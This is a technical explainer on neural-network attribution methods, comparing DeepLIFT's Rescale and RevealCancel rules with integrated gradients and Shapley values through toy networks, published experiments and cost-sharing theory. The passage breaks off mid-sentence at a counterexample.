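The gradient can be misleading even when a unit is not completely flat, as with the sigmoid. As z rises from a reference of 0 to 10, the sigmoid's value rises from 0.5 to almost 1. Gradient × input gives z a score of about 0.0005, while DeepLIFT gives it about 0.5, the actual change. At z = 20, gradient × input is practically zero, but the DeepLIFT score is still about 0.5 because the multiplier halves when z doubles.

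Integrated gradients, which averages the slope of the whole network along the line from the reference, gives the same scores as DeepLIFT on both toy networks. In her slides *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning*, Shrikumar works this out for a network that levels off between 0.4 and 0.6 as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. She takes the gradient at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last three, so the average is 0.5 and each input gets a score of 0.5. In the threshold network, the average slope is again 0.1/10.1, and multiplying by 10.1 gives a score of 0.1.

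Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that integrated gradients solves both the saturation and threshold problems, though it requires more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-input version of the flat network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to criticise plain gradients, and acknowledged that DeepLIFT's large step gets past the flat region. Saturation and thresholds are therefore good reasons to prefer either method to a single gradient, but not to prefer DeepLIFT to integrated gradients.

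### When the whole stretch is flat

Averaging helps only if the curve rises or falls somewhere between the reference and the actual input. At x = 9 in the threshold network, the weighted sum has risen from −10 to −1, but the ReLU's output has stayed at zero, so both methods give x a score of zero.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) treats such zeros as a failure. Its example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), where the gradient is zero even though either feature would raise the output if it were large enough. The objection is fair if the goal is to find what could change the output. But DeepLIFT and integrated gradients divide the difference between the output and its reference value among the inputs, and here that difference is zero.

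A score of zero is harder to justify when it comes from an unsuitable reference. If the reference for the flat network is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), y is already 1 at the reference. For the input (1, 1), i₂ then gets a score of 0 instead of 0.5, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually ends in a sigmoid or softmax, which can also saturate. The Rescale rule prevents the scores from vanishing there, but the total divided among the features is small. That is why, in the earlier example with the output σ(x₁ + x₂), the score of x₁ is 0.5 at (50, 0) but only 0.25 at (100, 100).

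In the 2016 version of this example, Shrikumar and colleagues keep x₁ at 100 and raise only x₂, from 0 to 100. The score of x₁ halves again, so the second, redundant feature must be the cause. Attributing the logit instead gives x₁ a score of 100 in both cases.

The lower score is a valid account of the probability. Either feature alone would bring the output almost to 1, so they share the credit, as the inputs of the flat network do. But if one compares scores across inputs, for instance to find out which DNA patterns a network generally relies on, a pattern would seem less important in sequences that contain other strong patterns, so Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the logit.

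Using the logit removes only the saturation caused by the last step. When Sundararajan and colleagues brightened 30 photographs from black to their normal intensity, both the probabilities and the logits of GoogleNet's top classes levelled off.

### Comparing the classes of a softmax

For a classifier with many classes, the logit has a drawback of its own. The softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

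p(class i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. A feature that raises all the logits by 4 has no effect on the classification, yet it gets a score of 4 for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the feature's mean contribution to all the classes:

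C′(x, zᵢ) = C(x, zᵢ) − (1/n) · [C(x, z₁) + … + C(x, zₙ)]

The feature that contributes 4 to every class now scores 0. A feature that contributes 5, 1 and 0 to three classes has a mean contribution of 2, so its scores become 3, −1 and −2. The normalised scores for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the average change across all the logits.

Without this correction, the scores for a single logit can be almost arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to all of a network's logits changes each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged.

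Lerma and Lucas demonstrated this on VGG19, an image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer and added 10 times that sum to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from the gradients at a late layer. The heatmaps for the logits moved to the top left corner of the image, whatever the picture showed, while those for the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas write that many of their considerations extend to DeepLIFT, but they did not test it. Subtracting the mean would protect DeepLIFT from this manipulation, because the added term contributes equally to every class and cancels out.

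Researchers still disagree about whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients and probabilities for methods that integrate gradients along a path. They argue that the probability of the correct class, unlike its logit, is enough to determine the training loss. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that integration-based methods perform better on logits.

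The two choices differ partly in how they treat the competing classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that a Grad-CAM heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. Each weight is proportional to the other class's probability, so the strongest competitors matter most. Subtracting the mean also compares the chosen class with the others, but weights them all equally, including those the network has practically ruled out.

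## Inputs that cancel each other: the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule gives each nonlinearity a single multiplier, which applies to every input to its weighted sum. If one input raises the sum and another lowers it, the two can cancel, and the multiplier then reflects only the net change. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule for such cases.

### The smaller of two numbers

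Their example is a network that computes the smaller of its two inputs:

z = i₁ − i₂

h = ReLU(z)

o = i₁ − h

If i₁ is larger, h equals i₁ − i₂, and subtracting h from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, h is 0 and the output is i₁. The network therefore computes o = min(i₁, i₂).

With a reference of zero for both inputs, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller one. When the actual input is (1, 3), z falls from 0 to −2, h stays at 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier at the ReLU is 0/(−2) = 0, so nothing passes back through h. Input i₁ gets a score of 1 through its direct connection to o, and i₂ gets 0. When the actual input is (3, 1), z and h both rise by 2, so the multiplier is 1. Input i₁ then contributes 3 directly and −3 through h, for a score of 0, and i₂ gets 1.

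Integrated gradients gives the same scores. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) has the form (α, 3α), so i₁ is always the smaller input, and the gradient along the line is 1 for i₁ and 0 for i₂. The Shapley values, however, are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 when the first input changes and rises to 1 when the second does, in either order.

Shrikumar and colleagues call the scores (1, 0) misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. At (3, 1), for example, the Rescale rule assigns i₂ a contribution of −1 to h, although i₂ could lower h only because i₁ had raised it. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a milder conclusion about the same function at the same input, (1, 3). They describe i₁ as the critical variable and consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

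A shop with one left glove and three right gloves can sell one pair. Another left glove would make a second pair and another right glove would not, which supports the answer that gives left gloves all the credit. But the shop would have no pair to sell without any right gloves, which supports the answer that divides the credit equally.

Another, less subjective argument for the equal division is that it avoids sudden jumps in the scores. At (0.99, 1), the Rescale rule and integrated gradients give scores of 0.99 and 0. At (1.01, 1), they give 0 and 1. The output barely changes, but all the credit moves from one input to the other. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised gradient × input for the same kind of jump in the threshold network. With an equal division, both scores stay close to 0.5.

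### Two orders, two parts

RevealCancel sorts the terms of a weighted sum by sign. The terms that have risen since the reference add up to Δz⁺, and the terms that have fallen add up to Δz⁻. The rule then treats these two parts as the players in a Shapley calculation. For a unit h = f(z), the positive part can come first or second, and its contribution is the average over the two orders:

Δh⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

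The first bracket is the effect of adding the positive part to the reference value. The second is its effect once the negative part is already there. Exchanging the two parts gives

Δh⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

Both orders start at f(z⁰) and end at f(z), so Δh⁺ and Δh⁻ add up to Δh. Each part has its own multiplier, Δh⁺/Δz⁺ or Δh⁻/Δz⁻.

In the minimum network at (1, 3), i₁ raises z by 1 and i₂ lowers it by 3. The calculation therefore uses the ReLU's value at four points: f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(−3) = 0 and f(−2) = 0.

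Δh⁺ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0 − 0) = 0.5

Δh⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0 − 1) = −0.5

Thus i₁ contributes 0.5 to h and i₂ contributes −0.5, although h has not changed. Since the output is i₁ − h, the score of i₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and that of i₂ is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. For any two positive inputs, the same calculation gives each half of the minimum.

If all the terms have moved in the same direction, one part is zero and the other accounts for all of Δh, so RevealCancel is identical to Rescale. It therefore also handles the flat network and the threshold network, where no input counteracts another.

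### Passing the parts through a weighted sum

After a nonlinearity, a unit's difference-from-reference has a positive and a negative part, and DeepLIFT uses a rule to carry both through the next weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The positive terms wᵢΔxᵢ make up Δy⁺, and the negative terms make up Δy⁻. The sign of an input's whole term therefore determines where both of its parts go. If Δx consists of +5 and −3 and the weight is 1, the term is +2, and both parts go into Δy⁺. If the weight is −1, the term is −2, and both parts go into Δy⁻.

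In the backward pass, the two parts of x therefore get the same multiplier from y:

- w × (multiplier of Δy⁺) if wΔx is positive
- w × (multiplier of Δy⁻) if wΔx is negative

If x feeds several units, DeepLIFT adds up these products. At the nonlinearity that produced x, it treats the two parts separately again, using each part's own ratio.

RevealCancel therefore uncovers cancellation only among the inputs to a single unit. In the example with +5 and −3, the formula for the next nonlinearity receives only their sum, +2.

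The minimum network needs a special case because Δh is 0, so its term in the output is neither positive nor negative. A multiplier of zero would keep the total correct, but it would discard Δh⁺ = +0.5 and Δh⁻ = −0.5 and give the scores (1, 0) again. Shrikumar and colleagues instead use half the weight for each of the positive and negative sides of the sum. The weight from h to o is −1, so Δh⁺ contributes −0.25 to each side of o, or −0.5 in total, and Δh⁻ contributes +0.5 in total.

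### How close the scores come to Shapley values

Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as a better approximation of Shapley values. The networks from the earlier sections show when it improves on Rescale. In each row of the table, the reference is zero for both inputs.

| Network | Input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
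| 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | (2, 1) | 7 and −4 | 6 and −3 | 6 and −3 |
| 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) | (2, 1) | 2/3 and 7/3 | 2/3 and 7/3 | 1 and 2 |

In the middle row, x₁ and x₂ change the first ReLU's weighted sum in opposite directions. One feature therefore makes up the positive part and the other the negative part, and RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values. In the last row, the error comes from the ReLU whose weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both features raise this sum, so both are in the positive part, and RevealCancel divides the credit between them as Rescale does.

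### How the rules share out interactions

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference between the two rules in general terms. It expands the change in a unit's output as a Taylor series, a sum of powers and products of the changes in its inputs. A term such as x₁² belongs to x₁, but a product such as x₁x₂² depends on both inputs, and attribution methods differ in how they divide it.

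Deng and colleagues show that, for a single layer, Rescale is equivalent to integrated gradients, and that both divide a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For example, they attribute one third of x₁x₂² to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. The Shapley value attributes half to each, because it divides every product equally among the inputs that occur in it.

RevealCancel treats a product the same way Rescale does if all its inputs push the weighted sum in the same direction. If some inputs raise the sum and others lower it, each group gets half, and the exponents determine the shares within each group. The next table shows the shares, in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, for an example from Deng and colleagues in which x₁ and x₃ raise the sum and x₂ lowers it.

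| Interaction term | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂² | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| x₁³x₂ | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| x₁x₃³ | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| x₁x₂x₃² | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

(In their own working, Deng and colleagues also give x₃ half of the first two terms, a slip, since x₃ does not occur in them.)

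They conclude that RevealCancel is closer to the Shapley value than Rescale is. That is true of the first two terms but not of the last, where x₂ gets half of the product because it is alone in its group. An equal share would be a third, which is closer to the quarter that Rescale gives it.

The two rules can be far apart even for a simple curve. Suppose that f(z) = z³, that the reference is zero, and that one input adds a = 2 to z while another adds b = −1. The output changes by

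(a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³ = 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1

Rescale gives the first input 8 − 8 + 2 = 2 and the second −1 − 4 + 4 = −1. RevealCancel splits both mixed terms in half, so the scores are 8 − 6 + 3 = 5 and −1 − 6 + 3 = −4. The two rules agree for f(z) = z² because the only mixed term is 2ab, in which both exponents are 1.

This analysis does not strictly apply to a ReLU, which has no Taylor series at its kink. Deng and colleagues suggest thinking of the smooth softplus curve instead. They also consider both ways of dividing a product reasonable. If the inputs are partners' investments, a partner who invested more deserves more of the profit, which favours integrated gradients. If they are neighbouring pixels, a brighter pixel should not get more credit than a darker one, which favours the Shapley value. The comparison with investors does not fit the minimum network, where integrated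 gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input.

### When cancellation is only noise

Shrikumar and colleagues do not recommend RevealCancel for every unit. Some units have a threshold that separates signal from noise, and below that threshold the best score for every input may be zero. In the threshold network y = ReLU(x − 10), suppose x is the sum of many small influences that together add 12 and subtract 6. Then x is 6, the output stays at zero, and Rescale gives every influence a score of zero.

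The RevealCancel formula also considers the positive part alone, and 12 would be enough to switch the unit on:

Δy⁺ = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (0 − 0) = 1

Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0 − 2) = −1

A unit that was off for both the reference and the actual input now sends scores of 1 and −1 back to its inputs. If the 12 and the 6 came from chance resemblances in the data, these scores will show up as noise.

The same pattern occurs in the minimum network at (1, 3), where the ReLU stays at 0 and RevealCancel sends back two opposite scores. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the scores there as correcting an error. The formula can't distinguish the two cases, so the user has to know, or guess, what the units in a layer do.

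### The tests of 2017

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on simulated DNA and on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images. For the digits, they trained a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image, followed by a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The reference was an image of all zeros, because zero is the background value in the digit images.

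The researchers tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target class from its score for the original class. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They used the change in the log-odds between the two classes to measure how far the network had shifted towards the target. They repeated this for 1,000 test images of the original class.

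DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced the largest shifts, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did only about as well as gradient × input. Its results were similar with 5 and 10 steps along the line, so a finer calculation would probably not have helped. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that a method without negative values has trouble telling classes apart.

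Erasing a pixel sets it to its reference value, which is the change the scores are supposed to explain, so in that respect the test suits the question well. But it covers only conversions that can be made by removing ink, and it uses one small network.

The DNA test used the same simulated 200-letter sequences that had shown the sudden jump in gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues knew where the important letters were because they had inserted the GATA1 and TAL1 patterns, or motifs, themselves, with up to three copies of each. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1 and detecting both together. The reference was the average frequency of each letter in the background, though using shuffled sequences as the reference also gave sensible results.

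A good method should give TAL1 a high score in the TAL1 task and a low one in the GATA1 task. In the task that requires both motifs, it should give both high scores, and the scores should be higher when the motifs occur together than when one occurs alone. As in the minimum network, neither input is enough by itself.

Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale throughout the network occasionally missed TAL1 in the task that requires both GATA1 and TAL1. In some sequences with both motifs, they gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input also avoided these misses, but it gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant. The RevealCancel scores fell into tiers because the credit for a motif was split among its copies in a sequence.

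The cleanest results came from using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the two convolutional layers. Using RevealCancel on all the layers gave noisier scores. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so when a unit stays off, its input may resemble its motif only by chance. Rescale passes nothing back from such a unit. The fully connected layer combines the detectors' results, and cancelling influences are more likely to matter there.

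This explanation fits the noise example above, but Shrikumar and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. On the digits, Rescale in the early layers made the results worse, so the mixture doesn't always help. Someone with a new network would have to try both settings, and outside a simulation they would seldom have a known answer to check the results against.

### Why the signs must be able to cross

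Other methods also separate positive from negative contributions, and many of them have a serious defect that DeepLIFT avoids. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) studied methods that, like DeepLIFT, replace the gradient's backward pass with their own rules. Most of these methods produce heatmaps that barely depend on the network's later layers. Since the last layer determines which class the network predicts, such a heatmap can't explain the prediction.

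The clearest case is a rule that several methods share, including one variant of LRP. Each unit divides its relevance only among the inputs that pushed it up, in proportion to their contributions, so no share is negative. Suppose every layer has two units. The first always passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 20% to the second, while the second passes them 30% and 70%. The table shows how the relevance is distributed after several layers, depending on where it started.

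| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% and 20% | 30% and 70% |
| 5 | 61.3% and 38.8% | 58.1% and 41.9% |
| 10 | 60.0% and 40.0% | 59.9% and 40.1% |

After ten layers, the starting point hardly matters, even though it is the only thing that distinguishes an explanation of "cat" from an explanation of "dog". Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

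DeepLIFT's rule for weighted sums prevents this. An input that has risen contributes to the positive part of the next unit through positive weights and to the negative part through negative weights. Relevance can therefore change sign at every layer, and the products contain both positive and negative numbers. With the Rescale rule, the two parts have the same multiplier, so the backward pass uses the ordinary signed weights.

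To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the crossings from DeepLIFT, so that the positive chain used only positive weights and the negative chain used only negative ones. This version converged, as they had predicted. The negative chain converges too because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries.

They ran their experiments on a small network and on two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images each. For DeepLIFT, they used the package by Shrikumar and colleagues and extended it to handle ResNet-50's shortcut connections. In one experiment, they compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class, using an index on which 1 means identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another experiment, they replaced the weights with random numbers,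 starting from the last layer. The converging methods' heatmaps stayed similar even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights.

They also started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors and measured how closely the results aligned. Nearly all the modified methods, apart from DeepLIFT and the basic form of LRP, reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The basic form of LRP is an exception because it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks.

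Among the methods with modified rules, only DeepLIFT passed all these tests. This is good evidence that its scores depend on the whole network, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct. It also gives no reason to prefer RevealCancel to Rescale, because DeepLIFT passes due to how it handles the weighted sums, not due to its rule for the nonlinearities.

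### Software with RevealCancel

Most current software offers only the Rescale rule. In June 2026, Captum's documentation still listed RevealCancel as planned for later releases. Two other libraries, DeepExplain and DeepSHAP, also lack it, according to the documentation of Shrikumar and colleagues' deeplift package. Like Captum, both compute DeepLIFT scores by replacing the derivatives inside backpropagation.

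That technique suits Rescale, which needs one ratio per nonlinearity. RevealCancel also needs separate totals for the rising and falling terms in each weighted sum, which an ordinary forward pass doesn't store. It must also carry two multipliers back from each nonlinearity, whereas backpropagation carries one number.

The deeplift package includes RevealCancel, and its default setting for genomics is the mixture of rules from the DNA test. But its developers tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, versions from 2018 and 2019, and it can automatically convert only a limited range of layers. In R, Koenen and Wright's package innsight accepts models from torch, keras and neuralnet. Its online documentation lists RevealCancel as an option alongside Rescale, the default.

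## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

DeepLIFT corrects for saturation at each unit. Integrated gradients leaves the network as it is and takes its ordinary gradient at many points between the reference and the actual input. If F is the function that the network computes, r the reference and x the actual input, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

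The number α marks a position on the straight line from r to x. The point r + α(x − r) is the reference at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. With a photograph and a black reference, the points on the line are the same photograph at increasing brightness. Since α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line. Multiplying this average rate by xᵢ − rᵢ gives the feature's contribution, so a feature that has the same value in the reference and the input always scores zero.

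Integrated gradients can be calculated by hand for the flat network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). At the point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's input is 1 − 2α, so the gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, an average of 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the line, so each scores 0.5.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a large network, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with the gradients at m equally spaced points:

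IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + (k/m)(x − r)), for k = 1, …, m

Computing the gradient at each point takes one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients can be implemented as a loop around the standard gradient function, without the replacement derivatives that DeepLIFT needs.

In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reported that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5% of the integral. For a translation network, which they described as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. They advised developers to check whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, and to increase the number of steps if they don't.

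Two toy networks from the earlier sections show why the number varies so much. The table gives the sum of the scores for each network. The sum should be 1 for the flat network at (1, 1) and 0.1 for the threshold network ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1. The slope of the ReLU at zero counts as 0, the usual convention in software.

| Steps | Flat network (exact: 1) | Threshold network (exact: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
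| 10 | 0.8 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.505 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.101 |
| 300 | 0.993 | 0.101 |

The threshold network is active only on the last 1% of the line. With 20 steps, one point falls in this stretch but represents 5% of the line, so the score is five times too large.

The check on the total would catch that error, but it can miss errors that cancel. For ReLU(x₁ − 10) − ReLU(x₂ − 10) at (10.1, 10.1), 20 steps give scores of 0.505 and −0.505. Their total is correct at 0, but the exact scores are 0.1 and −0.1. A more reliable test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

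### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a function's slope equals the function's total change. Let g(α) be the network's output at position α on the line:

g(α) = F(r + α(x − r))

Then g(0) = F(r) and g(1) = F(x). As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − rᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r))

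Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores, and integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0). Therefore

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(r)

Because the scores add up, Sundararajan and colleagues could express them as percentages of the output of a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the output and all other pairs for −3%.

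The proof of completeness needs care because a ReLU has no derivative at its kink. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its slope integrates to 0, not 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Common networks meet this condition.

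They also had to require F to have a derivative at almost every point of the line itself. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no derivative anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because its kink runs along that whole line. Software still returns scores here, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. The formula x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives scores of 0 and 1, while the equivalent formula x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives 1 and 0. With a softplus in place of the ReLU, both formulas give 0.5 and 0.5.

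This problem does not arise when the line only crosses kinks. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved that in this case the softplus scores approach those of the ReLU network as the softplus becomes sharper.

### The list of axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separates a poor attribution method from a poor network. If one alters the highest-scoring pixels and the output falls, the reason may be that the network has never seen such a damaged image. Measuring how much of the score lies on the labelled object is no better, since the surroundings can be real evidence, like the leaf under a butterfly. They therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have, whatever the network. Besides completeness, there are five:

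| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the reference differ in one feature only, and their outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score. | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so x must not score zero. |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the function does not depend scores zero. | For F = x₁², the score of x₂ is zero. |
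| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. | The formulas x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) must give x the same score. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores. | A feature that scores 2 in one network and 4 in another scores 3 for their average. |
| Symmetry preservation | Two features that are interchangeable in the function get equal scores if they have equal actual values and equal reference values. | For σ(x₁ + x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features score the same. |

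Gradient × input satisfies implementation invariance but violates sensitivity (a), because the gradient in the first example is zero at x = 2. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity (a) but violates implementation invariance, as the next section shows.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms wherever the integral exists. It uses only the derivatives of F, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Derivatives and integrals are both linear, so the attributions are too. A feature without influence has a derivative of zero everywhere and therefore gets zero attribution. If two interchangeable features have equal values at the baseline and at the input, they are equal at every point on the line between them, so their derivatives match and they get equal attributions.

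Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) wrote that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noted that this is not true of every method, since a method could credit the whole change to a feature that had stayed the same. Integrated gradients gives such a feature no credit because the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is zero, so completeness does imply sensitivity (a) for this method.

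Identical scores led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the architecture of another molecular network. Several atoms had the same score despite being bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture made all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contribute identically.

### Other paths from the reference to the input

The straight line is only one way to get from r to x. Let γ(α) be any path that starts at r and ends at x, and let γᵢ′(α) be the rate at which feature i changes along it. A path method gives feature i the score

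∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

At each small step along the path, the method multiplies the change in a feature by the gradient at that point and adds the result to the feature's attribution. On the straight line, γᵢ′ is always xᵢ − rᵢ, and the formula reduces to integrated gradients. The proof of completeness and the arguments for implementation invariance, linearity and sensitivity (b) work for any reasonably smooth path.

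The scores depend on the path from the reference to the actual input. For F = x₁x₂, with a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1), the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. On the straight line both derivatives rise evenly from 0 to 1, so each feature scores 0.5. If x₁ rises first instead, x₂ is still 0, so the output doesn't change and x₁ scores 0. When x₂ then rises, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ scores 1.

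| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In Lerma and Lucas's geometric version of this example, the path runs through a square with sides of length 1. The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The areas always add up to 1, but a suitable path can divide the square in any proportion.

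One can also average the scores from several paths. The Shapley value averages over the paths that switch the features one at a time, which here gives (0.5, 0.5). It satisfies completeness and every axiom in the table, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged.

### The origin in cost sharing

The mathematics is much older than deep learning. Suppose several departments share a telephone system whose cost depends on how much each uses it. The cost-sharing problem is to divide the bill among them. The departments' demands correspond to the features, the cost function to the network, and zero demand from every department to the reference.

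In a 1974 book, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of tiny players. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan developed this into a way of setting prices for jointly produced goods and services. They applied it to internal telephone billing in a paper published in 1978. The price of each unit is its marginal cost, averaged as all demands grow from zero in fixed proportions. This is the formula for integrated gradients with a reference of zero.

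Cutting each feature into small increments and treating every increment as a separate player links the Shapley value to integrated gradients. As the cuts become finer, the Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value, a result that *OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses to explain networks whose inputs are continuous functions. For F = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the ordinary Shapley value of x₁ is 0.5. If each feature is split into halves that arrive in random order, the halves of x₁ together get 7/12, or about 0.58. With tenths, the total is 0.65, and in the limit it is 2/3, which is the score from integrated gradients. The two methods follow the same principle, except that integrated gradients adds each feature gradually instead of all at once.

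Sundararajan and colleagues also drew on this literature to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. They took the theorem from *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), where Friedman proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. In an earlier working paper, Friedman described these methods as weighted averages of possibly infinitely many paths. The Shapley value is such an average, so the theorem cannot single out methods that use one path.

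### What went missing on the way to networks

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found a more serious gap. Friedman's proof covers only smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when a demand rises, and only methods that never charge anyone a negative share. These conditions are natural for splitting a telephone bill, but a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attribution scores can be negative. Without these conditions, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the four axioms.

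Their counterexample again uses F = x₁x₂, now with a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 0). The path takes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

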